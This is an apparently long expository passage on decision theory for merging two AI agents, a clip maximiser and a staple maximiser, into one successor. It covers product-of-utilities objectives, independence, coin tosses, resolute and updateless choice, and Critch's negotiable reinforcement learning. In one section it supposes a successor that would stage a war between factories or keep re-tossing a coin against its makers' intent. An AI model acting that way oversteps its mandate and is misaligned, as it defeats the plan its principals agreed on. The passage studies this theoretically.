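The other three axioms hold. W gives every lottery a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, and the number changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the ranking is also continuous. The successor's objective is therefore well defined over lotteries. We can learn almost nothing about it from outcomes alone, because a universe of clips, a universe of staples and a universe with neither all score 0 when they are certain. An agent with a utility function that tied all three would be indifferent between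 all lotteries over them.

That three-way tie is also a defect. The clip agent prefers guaranteed clips to guaranteed ruin and the staple agent is indifferent between them, so a successor acting for both should prefer clips.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

For some forty years before Dai's message, economists had argued about groups that prefer a coin flip to either of its results. Harsanyi's theorem, which makes a group's utility function a weighted sum of its members', assumes that the group satisfies independence. Peter Diamond attacked that assumption in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), using an example that Epstein and Segal retell in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin between them. If it is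 indifferent about which of them gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing the coin. Many people think the coin is better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

Cases like this one challenge independence, which can otherwise look harmless. Segal's lecture slides, *Randomization and Fairness*, present two statements. The first is that flipping a coin is a good way to decide which of your two children gets a free ticket to Hawaii. The second concerns a game show where you choose between two options and the host tosses a coin. On tails, you win whatever is in a locked box. On heads, a charity gives a million dollars to the schools of one of two counties, depending on which option you chose. The second statement is that if you are indifferent between the counties, you are indifferent between the options. Both statements sound right.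 But anyone who loves both children equally and thinks the coin is strictly better than simply giving one of them the ticket has rejected the principle they accepted in the game show.

Harsanyi kept independence and denied that the coin has any value. He replied in 1975 that the axiom applies to social decisions as much as to individual ones. A lottery doesn't produce an equal distribution, since one person still ends up with everything. He also asked why, if chance did make things fair, an official lottery would be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

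He also advised anyone who finds the weighted sum insufficiently egalitarian to reject the premise that ties the group's preferences to those of its members, and to keep the axioms of rationality. The coin-conditional function fits this advice quite well, but the product keeps the premise and violates the independence axiom. It depends only on the two agents' expected utilities, so it ranks two options equally whenever both agents do.

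This may be worse than it sounds, because Diamond's preference also violates State Dominance, a very widely accepted condition, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. State Dominance requires you to be indifferent between two options if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. If the coin lands heads, A gets the good, and if it lands tails, B gets it. Those outcomes are equally good, so however the coin lands, the result is no better than if the good had been given outright to A or B. Yet people prefer the coin.

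Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preference anyway. They argue that chances are objective features of a situation that people can reasonably care about, and that many chances have diminishing value, so a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. For example, if we value a chance at its square root, half chances for two people are worth about 1.41 together, while a certainty for one person and no chance for the other is worth 1. They leave open whether we should then abandon State Dominance or include in the description of each outcome the chances that led to it.

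The second choice is awkward for a merger. To the clip agent, a half chance of clips is worth exactly half as much as certain clips, so the diminishing value has to be new in the merged agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes, including one that yields "clips, when staples had an even chance" with certainty. That lottery can't exist, because staples have no chance if clips are certain.

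### What replaces independence

Epstein and Segal wanted a theory that respects Diamond's preference without letting a group rank lotteries however it likes. They assumed that each individual satisfies all the usual axioms, and that the group satisfies continuity and prefers one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. They replaced the group's independence axiom with two conditions on lotteries P and Q that the group ranks equally.

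Under mixture symmetry, a coin giving P with probability 1/3 and Q with probability 2/3 is exactly as good as one with the odds reversed, and the same holds for any other odds. The reasoning is that if the competing claims balance, favouring one side should be no better than favouring the other by the same amount. Under randomisation preference, if some individual prefers P and another prefers Q, a fair coin between P and Q is strictly better than either. This condition doesn't apply if everyone is indifferent, because fairness isn't at stake.

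They proved that a group meets all these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that when two different points score the same, the point halfway between them scores more. One direction of the proof is easy to picture, because a quadratic function traces a parabola along the line between two tied points. Since both ends are at the same height, the parabola is symmetrical about the middle, which gives mixture symmetry, and quasi-concavity makes the middle a peak. The other direction relies on *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991), which introduced mixture symmetry for choices under risk and showed that it is weaker than independence.

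One family of these functions has a parameter k, which is at least 0 and less than 1. For two agents with expected utilities u₁ and u₂, it is

k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

At k = 0 this is twice the product. As k approaches 1 it approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which puts options in the same order as the plain sum. Epstein and Segal showed that it can also be written as a reward for a high average utility minus a penalty for the spread between people, with a smaller penalty as k rises. In the running example it gives these results:

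| k | Best chance of clips | Clip agent | Staple agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| 0.9 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.425 |
| 0.98 | 0.760 | 0.722 | 0.226 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The staple agent accepts the merger only if k is below about 0.93. When k is close to 1, the successor again makes clips and ignores the coin.

With a small positive k, certain clips score k and certain ruin scores 0, which fixes the defect in the product. But the two agents' utilities then need a common unit again, because doubling the clip agent's utilities doubles u₁u₂ and quadruples u₁², which changes the relative weights of the terms.

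Of the two new conditions, randomisation preference is the one a merger needs. Mixture symmetry is harder to justify, and Epstein and Segal had to reject a similar-sounding condition for three tied lotteries. Under that condition, swapping the probabilities of the first two never matters, whatever the probability of the third. If the third lottery is a copy of the second, this implies that all odds between the first two are equally good, so a coin flip between them is no better than either one. Epstein and Segal answered that the third lottery destroys the symmetry between the other two. That is a fair answer, but it shows how narrow the intuition behind mixture symmetry is.

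Two AIs of unequal strength would have a more practical reason to reject mixture symmetry. They may want the odds to favour the stronger one, even though the successor ranks getting clips for certain and getting staples for certain equally. Epstein and Segal would regard that as a bias that contradicts the equal ranking, but bargaining agents would have agreed to it.

Segal also describes an approach by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in which the individuals themselves have the taste for randomisation. Each person has self-interested preferences, a separate sense of what is fair, and actual preferences that combine the two. Humans may well be like this. The clip agent and the staple agent have no sense of fairness, so only the successor could value the coin flip itself.

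### Geometric rationality

In 2022 the researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a wider definition of rationality that permits a preference for randomising. Take a probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval, which we can take to run from 0 to 1. An agent is geometrically rational if there is some such P for which it ranks lottery M at least as high as lottery L exactly when

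G_{U∼P} E_{O∼L} U(O) ≤ G_{U∼P} E_{O∼M} U(O)

E is the ordinary average and G the geometric average, which multiplies numbers together after raising each to the power of its weight. To score a lottery, first take one utility function U and average it over the lottery's outcomes O in the ordinary way. Do this for every utility function. Then take the geometric average of the results, using the probabilities in P as weights. With weight w on the clip agent and 1−w on the staple agent, the score is

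E[U₁]^w · E[U₂]^(1−w)

With equal weights, this is the square root of W, so it ranks lotteries in the same order as W. The fair flip scores 0.472 and both pure options score 0. If P puts all its weight on one utility function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Garrabrant's definition therefore includes the agents that von Neumann and Morgenstern described, along with others.

The definition uses an ordinary average over the coin's results to score the flip for each agent, then a geometric average to combine the agents' scores. The first average has to be ordinary so that a half chance scores above zero. If it were geometric too, the clip agent's score for a fair flip between certain clips and certain staples would be √(1 × 0) = 0, and the coin would lose its value. The second average has to be geometric, or at least curved in the same direction, so that giving each agent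 a half chance scores higher than giving one agent certainty. If it were ordinary too, the result would be the weighted sum.

Agents that have bargained over a coin can set the weights to match it, because the highest score on the line between the two single-minded options is always at p = w. If they agree on a 0.6 chance of clips, they can set the exponent to 0.6, and a 0.6 coin becomes the successor's unique best choice. With the weighted sum, they had to use the same weight, 0.94/1.89, for every bargain.

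Garrabrant wants randomisation for the sake of fairness between the parts of an agent. His example is a married couple, treated as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of being offered a job he would love in California, which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the offer. Because Bob does so well in that case, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

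An invented example shows how the product leads to this. Bob assigns utilities of 0.1 to Atlanta, 0.6 to Boston and 1 to California, and Alice assigns them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.230 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.184 |

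Mixing the same 80% chance of California into Atlanta and Boston reverses the couple's preference between them, which independence forbids.

A critic replied that the couple could get the same behaviour from an ordinary utility function that uses Bob's utilities if the job offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. This is the coin-conditional function with the job offer in place of the coin. The critic found it cleaner because an agent would then care about events in the world and its preferences wouldn't depend on its own beliefs.

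The two objectives agree when the chance of an offer is 80%, but they differ when it is low. With the invented utilities, the couple that uses the product chooses Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of an offer is above 1/6. At 10% it would choose Boston, because Bob's prospects in California are too slim to count as his share. The conditional function sends the couple to Atlanta at any probability. So whether it is a fault for preferences to depend on beliefs is the same question as whether fairness should take account of how likely each side was to win. For a merger by a coin with known odds, the conditional function has no disadvantage in this respect, but its weakness is that the successor may rig the coin.

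### Where zero is

The product doesn't depend on the agents' units, but it does depend on their zero points, which are just as arbitrary. Adding 1 to all of the clip agent's utilities changes none of its preferences. Pursuing clips for certain still scores 0, but the fair flip now scores 1.475 × 0.47 = 0.693 and pursuing staples scores 1 × 0.94 = 0.94, so the successor makes staples and ignores the coin.

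So the agents have to fix the zero points in the successor's objective. Garrabrant's theory works best for quantities with an obvious zero, such as money or coconuts. The agents could instead use the disagreement point, as in Nash's bargaining solution, which is the utility each would get alone (here 0.4). The successor would then rank lotteries by (E[U₁] − 0.4)(E[U₂] − 0.4). The fair flip scores 0.075 × 0.07, about 0.005. But a universe with neither clips nor staples scores (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the successor would prefer that universe to the coin flip even though both agents would be worse off. A later exposition of Garrabrant's theory avoids this problem by first discarding every option that leaves either agent worse off than it would be alone. The successor's objective has to include this filter as well as the formula.

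The same exposition identifies a problem with larger mergers. Suppose two groups have each merged in this way and then merge with each other, measuring each group's gain from what it would get without the other. The resulting objective generally differs from the one all the members would have reached by bargaining together. In Dai's picture of AIs that merge until only one is left, the last AI's goals would then depend on which AIs had merged with each other first.

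### Does a group have preferences at all?

Some economists would say that Garrabrant's couple has a decision rule but no preferences. A commenter on his example took this view, arguing that people adopt rules for settling disputes for practical reasons, such as preventing lies or saving time, and that a rule can serve those purposes without the consistency we expect of preferences. The commenter thought that calling such a rule a kind of rationality misleads readers into believing it is a rival to expected utility. Garrabrant asked whether Bob has preferences and, if so, what Bob has that the couple lacks.

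Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, discusses an earlier version of this argument. The economist James Buchanan had complained that Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice tests whether groups are rational, when only individuals have values. Arrow answered that his theory was about rules that people may accept for convenience, without treating the results as anybody's evaluation. Levi thought Arrow had conceded too much, since economists already treat families and firms as agents with aims. For Levi, a person, group or automaton is an agent if we can ascribe beliefs, values and choices to it and it makes sense to hold those choices to standards of rationality. A group can meet this test even though we could redescribe its choice as many individual choices, since we could also redescribe a person's choice as events among neurons.

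A merged AI is easier to classify as an agent than a couple is. It is one machine with one objective, and after the merger no members remain whose separate choices could explain what it does, so it is an agent by Levi's test. But the test also makes it subject to the standards of rational choice, so its builders can't excuse a violation of independence by calling the objective a mere rule. They have to argue that independence isn't one of those standards. The commenter appealed to Harsanyi's theorem to show that only a weighted sum counts as a group preference. That argument is circular, because the theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence.

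Levi also doubted that a rational agent must have settled all conflicts among its values before it chooses, which both sides tend to assume. The product only partly settles the conflict between clips and staples. It ranks one lottery highest but leaves guaranteed clips and guaranteed staples tied.

### Paying the loser

Another critic thought that Alice and Bob should use money. If Bob gets his way and pays Alice for it, both can be better off than if they flip a coin. Garrabrant agreed that people who can transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then make a payment. He had chosen the example of where to spend the rest of one's life because no payment seemed likely to be adequate for such a large decision.

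The clip agent can't compensate the staple agent at all, since each needs 60% of the universe. Even if the staple agent valued a 40% share at 0.2, a successor that used the other 60% for clips would give it at most 0.2, half of what it expects from war.

Even when compensation is possible, it can do worse than a coin toss. Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. If they toss a coin for the health and split the money evenly, each expects 5 + 2 = 7. If the loser of the toss gets all the money as compensation, each expects (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. Because the second unit of money adds only 1, both would rather risk losing the toss without compensation. So the critic is right when the agents can compensate the loser with something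 the loser values enough, but in the clip and staple case they have nothing to offer.

### Can an agent randomise its own action?

The most radical objection is that it makes no sense for an agent to prefer randomising its own action. One commenter argued that probabilities describe what an agent doesn't know, and an agent knows what it is doing. It can be unsure what it will do while it waits for information, but once it has the information and acts, the probability of that action is 1. An agent that insists on a 50% chance is refusing to learn from what it has seen.

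This is a good argument against an agent that tries to be random by an act of will, but it has less force against a successor with a coin. Before the toss, the successor chooses a policy, "clips on heads, staples on tails". It can know exactly what this policy is without knowing which item it will make, because the probability of 1/2 comes from the coin. The successor therefore needs a source of randomness that it can't predict. If it used a random number generator whose output it could work out in advance, the policy would amount to certain clips or certain staples, and W would be 0.

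The objection still partly holds, because once the successor has seen how the coin landed, it no longer has the lottery it valued at 0.223 and must choose between making one item and tossing again.

### Dai's "irrational" successor

Dai concluded that two rational agents may be able to agree only on a successor that is irrational by the standard definition. The product is a precise objective for such a successor, which confirms that one can exist. The successor's ranking satisfies three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity and continuity) and breaks only independence, which Diamond and Garrabrant think a group has good reason to break. Anyone who agrees with Harsanyi would still call the successor irrational, even though two rational agents built it because each was better off that way.

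The word "only" is harder to defend. The agents can toss the coin first and build a successor with U₁ or U₂ depending on the result, or they can seal the result in an envelope and write a utility function that refers to it. Either way, the successor satisfies every axiom. Dai's conclusion holds if the agents can do neither and nothing about how the successor chooses may count as part of the outcome. The successor then has to prefer the flip to both of its results, which violates independence.

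## Does the merged agent still follow the coin once it has landed?

Before the toss, a successor that multiplies the two agents' expected utilities ranks tossing a fair coin above every other option. Suppose the coin lands heads and the successor applies the same rule to its next choice. Making clips or making staples would leave one agent with zero utility, so each option scores 0. Another toss scores 0.223, the same as the first, so the successor tosses again.

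The second toss puts the successor back in the same position, and so does every later one. Even if each toss used up 1% of its remaining chance of success with either item, another toss would still score more than 0, so the successor would keep tossing until it had almost nothing left to build with. The original agents would then get almost nothing, although a war would have given each of them 0.4.

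Limiting the number of tosses helps less than one might expect, because after the last toss the product is 0 whether the successor makes clips, staples or neither. The successor may obey the coin then, but its objective gives it no reason to make anything.

### Risks that have passed

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrated the problem with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. In the version that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives, she would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin for it. Suppose the coin favours Abbie. If the mother considers only what she can still do, she faces the same three options with the same preferences among them, so she should toss again. Few parents would, because Ben has already had an even chance of getting the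 treat, and that chance still counts even though he lost.

Machina's answer applies to any agent that violates independence. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that the agent should treat a risk it has already run as "consumed" rather than "irrelevant". At a later decision, it evaluates each action as part of the whole original lottery, including the branches that can no longer happen.

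Suppose the successor sees heads and would have made staples on tails. The two ways of scoring its options give different results:

| Action after heads | Score if only the future counts | Score if the tails branch counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Make clips | 0 | 0.223 |
| Make staples | 0 | 0 |
| Toss again and obey the second toss | 0.223 | 0.167 |

In the last column, making clips after heads completes a fair toss. If the successor tossed again instead, the overall chance of clips would be only 1/4, because tails on the first toss would already have led to staples. So the successor has a reason to obey the coin.

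That reason to follow the coin depends on having a definite plan for tails. Suppose the successor would have tossed again after tails. Making clips after heads would then give clips an overall chance of 3/4, which scores 0.167, while tossing again after heads would restore the even chance. Tossing twice whatever the first result would be consistent but pointless. The successor therefore has to compare complete plans, and any disadvantage to tossing then favours the plan with one toss.

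The textbook's preferred solution is to redescribe the outcomes, as in the example of Alice, Bob and the candy. If the mother counts the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, she can stop after one toss without considering branches that are no longer possible. But the description has to distinguish a fair toss from a repeat toss made because she didn't like the first result, or she could keep tossing until Ben wins.

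### Why breaking independence makes plans unstable

The successor's problem is an instance of a more general one, which Lotito illustrates with a 1968 example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8.55 you announce what you will choose if the ball is white. At 9.00 you draw a white ball, and at 9.05 you make the choice.

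People with the preferences that Allais described announce that they will take the certain million if Q is also $1 million, and the gamble if Q is nothing. But by 9.05 they can no longer win Q, and their choice is the same whatever Q was. If they look only at what they can still get, they will choose the same way in both cases, so in one case they will not do what they announced.

Peter Hammond turned this into a proof in 1988, using two requirements. Dynamic consistency means that an agent does at each stage what it planned to do there. Consequentialism (unrelated to the moral theory of that name) means that its choice at each stage depends only on what can still happen. Together, the two requirements imply independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, uses this result to defend agents that violate the axiom. Such an agent has to give up one of the requirements, but it can choose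 which. If it gives up consequentialism and keeps to its plans, nobody can exploit it by getting it to change its mind halfway.

(Lotito lists reduction as a third premise. An agent could also escape the proof by caring how many stages a gamble has, but this wouldn't help two agents that care only about clips and staples.)

Hammond had earlier described a person deciding whether to take an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would next prefer to abstain, and would least like to become an addict. Once addicted, though, they will prefer to keep taking it. There are three ways to choose in such a situation. A *myopic* chooser does whatever looks best at each stage. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and rejects any plan it won't carry out. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out, an approach the philosopher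 Edward McClennen developed in 1990.

| Way of choosing | Potential addict | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | takes the drug and becomes addicted | tosses the coin again and again |
| Sophisticated | never takes the drug | looks for a toss it can't overrule |
| Resolute | takes the drug and stops in time | tosses once and obeys |

A sophisticated successor foresees that it would never obey an ordinary coin toss, so the toss has no value to it. It would do better to build a machine that tosses the coin and starts production before the successor can interfere. If it can't build one, it might prefer to stage a war between a clip factory and a staple factory, because a war scores 0.16 and its outcome decides which product gets made.

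### When foresight makes both agents worse off

Foresight doesn't always stop the successor from tossing again. Suppose it can toss at most twice, it obeys the coin when it has no tosses left, and the delay before a second toss lowers its chance of success with either item by 0.01. After the first toss, obeying scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.47 × 0.465, or about 0.219, so it tosses again. The successor can predict this from the start, but it still makes the first toss because its only alternatives, making clips or staples without a toss, score 0.

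| Plan | Clip agent | Staple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the first toss | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Toss twice and obey the second | 0.470 | 0.465 |

An available plan would make both agents better off, and the successor ranks it higher. The first version of *On The Independence Axiom* presented sophisticated choosers as safe from exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that this is wrong on the usual definition of a money pump, which requires only that an agent who knows in advance what choices it will face pays for something it could have kept for free. The author accepted the correction.

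Gustafsson (2021) makes a similar objection to ex-ante prioritarianism in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. This ethical theory adjusts each person's expected well-being to give priority to those who expect less, then adds up the adjusted figures. Gustafsson argues that the theory prescribes sequences of choices that lower everyone's expected well-being.

The product rule has the same form once we take logarithms. A logarithm grows fastest when the expected utility is small, so the agent that expects less gets priority. The two-toss example is the kind of sequence that Gustafsson warns about, but the objection applies only if the successor rescores its options after each event. If it chooses one plan at the start and keeps to it, no other available plan would have been better for both agents, because such a plan would have had a larger product.

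### Is it rational to be resolute?

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* summarised a dilemma for resolute choosers from Gustafsson's later work on money pumps. If the agent still has its original preferences when the time comes to carry out the plan, it acts against them, which looks irrational. If its preferences have changed by then, its good behaviour does not defend the ones it started with.

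The essay's author replied that the dilemma is circular, because it equates an agent's real preferences at a late stage with those it would have if the earlier stages had never happened. An agent whose preferences concern the whole course of events can have the same preferences at every stage, and following the plan satisfies them.

This reply works for the successor if the product applies to complete plans from the moment of the merger. The successor then prefers to make clips after heads, as the last column of the first table shows. But its designers have to specify this, because the formula W(L) doesn't determine whether L starts at the merger or at the present moment. If L starts at the present moment, the successor never stops tossing the coin.

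Another commenter thought that an agent that gives up consequentialism passes over an option that would better satisfy its preferences in its actual circumstances. If money pumps are bad because they leave an agent with less than it could have had, the commenter argued, this should be bad for the same reason. But it isn't obvious what the successor gives up by obeying the coin. Once the coin has landed, neither clips nor staples would be better for both original agents, and another toss would help the staple agent only by halving the clip agent's chance.

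### Alice, Bob and the penny

Garrabrant discussed the same issue with his example of the married couple. With the invented utilities from the previous section, the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta if those are the only options, but prefers Atlanta as the fallback when Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California.

Someone might try to make money from this. They first let the couple choose between the two plans, and the couple chooses the one with Atlanta as the fallback. They then reveal that Bob didn't get the job and offer to switch the couple to Boston for a penny. If the couple considers only Atlanta and Boston, they accept, and so pay for a move they could have had for free by choosing the other plan.

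In the essay's version, the agent pays to swap one plan for the other before the uncertainty resolves, then pays again afterwards to swap back.

Garrabrant answered that the couple doesn't want to switch. Bob did very well in the worlds where he got the job, so he can accept a loss in this one. The couple is *updateless*, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, whatever it has since observed. It knows that Bob didn't get the job, but it still cares about the worlds in which he did.

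One reader asked what it can mean for the couple to prefer Boston to Atlanta if it refuses to trade Atlanta for Boston. The most sensible answer is that the preference describes what the couple would choose if California had never been possible. Another objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston and keeps his promise only because breaking it would upset Alice. That may well be true of a real Bob, but a merged AI has no second party to disappoint, so it needs some other reason to keep to the plan.

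In Garrabrant's extension of the example, the couple has an offer and has decided on California without ever discussing a fallback. Overnight the money disappears and the employer withdraws the offer. The couple might still choose Atlanta, because that is what it would have agreed on if it had considered the possibility earlier. A resolute couple has no plan to keep here, but an updateless couple can work out what it would have planned.

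The couple then has to decide how far back to go, because its choice of fallback depends on Bob's chance of an offer. If the chance was 10% when he applied and 80% after a good interview, the couple gets Boston by going back to the application and Atlanta by going back to just after the interview. For the clip agent and the staple agent, the obvious point to go back to is when they agreed to merge.

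### The conditional utility function doesn't need a commitment

The critic's proposal to use Bob's utilities if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't has an advantage here. Once the couple learns that there is no offer, it values Atlanta at 0.6 and Boston at 0.2, so it turns down the switch without having to remember the California worlds.

The critic's table appears to contain a slip. It gives Alice a utility of 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 for the other two cities, but in the merged function the 0.3 appears beside "California without an offer" and Atlanta gets 0. With the function as printed, the couple would be indifferent between Atlanta and Boston whenever the offer didn't come. Swapping the two entries makes the function do what the critic described.

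An agent with a conditional function keeps to its plan because the function fixes the response to each event in advance, whatever the event's probability. For the same reason, the function can't reproduce the product rule in general. If the couple wants its response to depend on the odds, it has to either rewrite the function whenever the odds change or use the product and commit to the result.

The odds are fixed and known for the clip agent and the staple agent, so a successor with the coin-conditional function follows the result of the toss without needing to commit to it beforehand. Any problems the successor has with the coin arise before the toss.

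### What a money pump proves

Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent without a utility function will pursue plans that are worse than others open to it. Critics have replied that the theorems usually cited don't show this. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which preferences fit a utility function, with no reference to exploitation.

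To show that an agent can be exploited, a money-pump argument needs premises about how the agent chooses as well as what it prefers. The penny argument shows that the couple loses money if it violates independence *and* rescores its options after the news about the job. An updateless couple, which doesn't rescore them, can violate independence without losing money. The argument is still useful to people designing a successor, because it shows that they can't specify a preference for the coin and leave the rest to ordinary step-by-step optimisation.

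### Keeping the weights fixed

The product rule and the weighted sum are more closely related than the endless tossing suggests. Suppose a plan gives the clip agent an expected utility of a and the staple agent b. If we change these by small amounts x and y, the product changes by approximately

b·x + a·y

Near any given plan, therefore, the product rule behaves like a weighted sum in which each agent's weight is the *other* agent's expected utility. The lower the staple agent's expected utility, the more a gain for it counts relative to an equal gain for the other agent.

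The fair coin gives the clip agent 0.475 and the staple agent 0.47. The weights at that point are therefore 0.47 on the clip agent's utility and 0.475 on the staple agent's, and the options score as follows:

- make clips: 0.47 × 0.95 = 0.4465
- make staples: 0.475 × 0.94 = 0.4465
- toss a fair coin: 0.47 × 0.475 + 0.475 × 0.47 = 0.4465

This is the tie from the original weighted sum, with both weights multiplied by the same number.

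The calculation also explains why the successor keeps tossing the coin. When it sees heads and considers making clips, it finds that the clip agent would get 0.95 and the staple agent 0. If it then recalculates the weights, they become 0 on clips and 0.95 on staples, so it favours the staple agent. After tails, recalculating makes it favour the clip agent.

If the successor instead keeps the weights it had before the toss, no option scores higher than making clips after heads. It also would not toss again if tossing used any resources. But making staples scores equally well, so only its commitment makes it follow the coin.

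The couple's fixed weights do more work. Take it as settled that the couple goes to California if Bob gets the offer. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback gives Bob 0.82 and Alice 0.28, so the weights are 0.28 on Bob and 0.82 on Alice. Atlanta then scores 0.520 and Boston 0.332. A couple that kept these weights after the bad news would prefer Atlanta outright and would have no use for the penny offer. (With these figures, the same weights would also favour Atlanta over California after an offer, which scores 0.444. The couple needs a commitment for that part of the plan.)

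The tie in the merger is as fragile as it was under the original weighted sum. If the successor learns that staples are slightly easier to make than it thought, it will still obey the coin only if its commitment to do so outweighs that difference.

### Three ways to make the successor obey

The agents could instruct the successor to follow the result of the coin toss. This is the simplest form of resolute choice, and it prevents the successor from tossing the coin again or changing sides on a small excuse. It works badly when something happens that the agents didn't anticipate in the instruction.

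For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that clips will prove impossible after the toss and a 5% chance that staples will, and that these can't both happen. A successor that makes only the item the coin selected will sometimes have an impossible task. Both agents would do better under the plan "obey the coin, but make the other item if the selected one proves impossible". The clip agent's expected utility rises from about 0.451 to 0.475, and the staple agent's from about 0.447 to 0.47.

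An updateless successor would follow the better plan even if nobody had written it down, because it follows whichever policy would have scored highest at the time of the merger. It follows the coin only where that policy does. This makes the calculation much harder, because the successor has to evaluate its response to an event together with its responses to all the events that didn't happen, and keep weighing them by the beliefs it had at the merger.

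Garrabrant thinks updatelessness undermines utility theory as a whole. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a December 2022 comment in which he called expected utility maximisation "a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for it assumed that an agent which makes an observation stops caring about the worlds where the observation came out differently. A later comment on the essay, apparently by Dai, traces updateless decision theory partly to a 2009 post claiming that uncertainty over one's own place in the world doesn't satisfy independence. But the first write-up of the theory still used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics. An agent can also be updateless and have a utility function, if it picks the policy with the highest expected utility at the start and keeps to it. So an updateless agent can violate independence safely, but doesn't have to.

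The third remedy is for the successor to stop valuing lotteries once the coin has landed. Before the toss, it arranges for its objective to change to U₁ on heads and U₂ on tails. After heads, it is an ordinary clip agent that values clips at 0.95 and staples at 0. It satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it does not want to toss again, and learning how easy staples are to make gives it no reason to make them.

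The successor has to make this arrangement before the toss. If it rescores its options after seeing heads, becoming a clip agent scores 0, so it will refuse. Before the toss, a toss that is certain to change its objective scores 0.223, more than any other option, so it has no reason to remove the mechanism.

In terms of Gustafsson's dilemma, the successor has changed its preferences, so its later conduct doesn't vindicate the product rule. The two original agents needn't mind, because they wanted a fair chance of clips or staples and didn't care about the rule itself. But they do lose something if the new objective counts only the winner's utility. A pure clip agent makes nothing useful when clips prove impossible, and it has no reason to give the staple agent leftover material that the staple agent might value. A small weight on the loser's utility helps here, as it would have helped the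 coin-conditional successor. If the objective becomes U₁ + 0.01U₂ on heads, the successor makes staples when it can't make clips, and otherwise still strongly favors clips.

The result is almost the same as tossing the coin first and then building a single-minded successor. The difference matters when the agents have to pool their resources before they can get a coin they both trust. Between pooling and the toss, the product rule gives the successor a strong reason to keep the toss fair. After the coin lands, the rule's only effect would be to make the successor toss again, but by then the successor's objective has changed.

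## What happens when the two agents hold different beliefs?

The clip agent and the staple agent want different things but agree on every probability. Agents with different priors may disagree about probabilities, which can prevent a merger even when there is something to gain from it. Dai originally proposed averaging the two agents' priors along with their utility functions, but later gave an example in which averaging the priors makes both agents refuse to merge.

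Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Starting the next day, they can try combinations for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

If the two AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than keeping the dollar. A successor with averaged priors gives each guess a probability of only 0.45. A try is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the 2 it costs, so the successor tries neither. Both AIs can work this out beforehand, so they refuse to merge.

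(The comparison assumes that each AI counts only its own dollar and its own winnings. If they shared a single purpose, each would expect the other to waste a dollar, and both would welcome a successor that saved the money.)

A successor that kept the two sets of beliefs apart could do better. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which combination to try first. If that combination opens the safe, the AI that guessed it gets the contents plus the other AI's unspent dollar. Otherwise the successor tries the second combination for the other AI. Each AI expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if its guess goes first and about 2.7 if it goes second, since it is almost sure the other guess will fail. The average is 3.6, so both now prefer to merge. In effect, they have made a bet in which each gives up its dollar only in a case it considers almost impossible.

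### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out the general form of such a successor. Two agents with different beliefs and utility functions choose a policy for it, and each judges the policy by its own beliefs. Each also knows what the other believes and has finished revising its own beliefs in response. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal for them if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, the successor always picks an action x that maximises

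w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, x]

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which are not negative and add up to 1.
- o is everything the successor has observed so far, and a is everything it has done.
- P₁(o | a) is the probability that the first agent's beliefs gave to those observations, given those actions.
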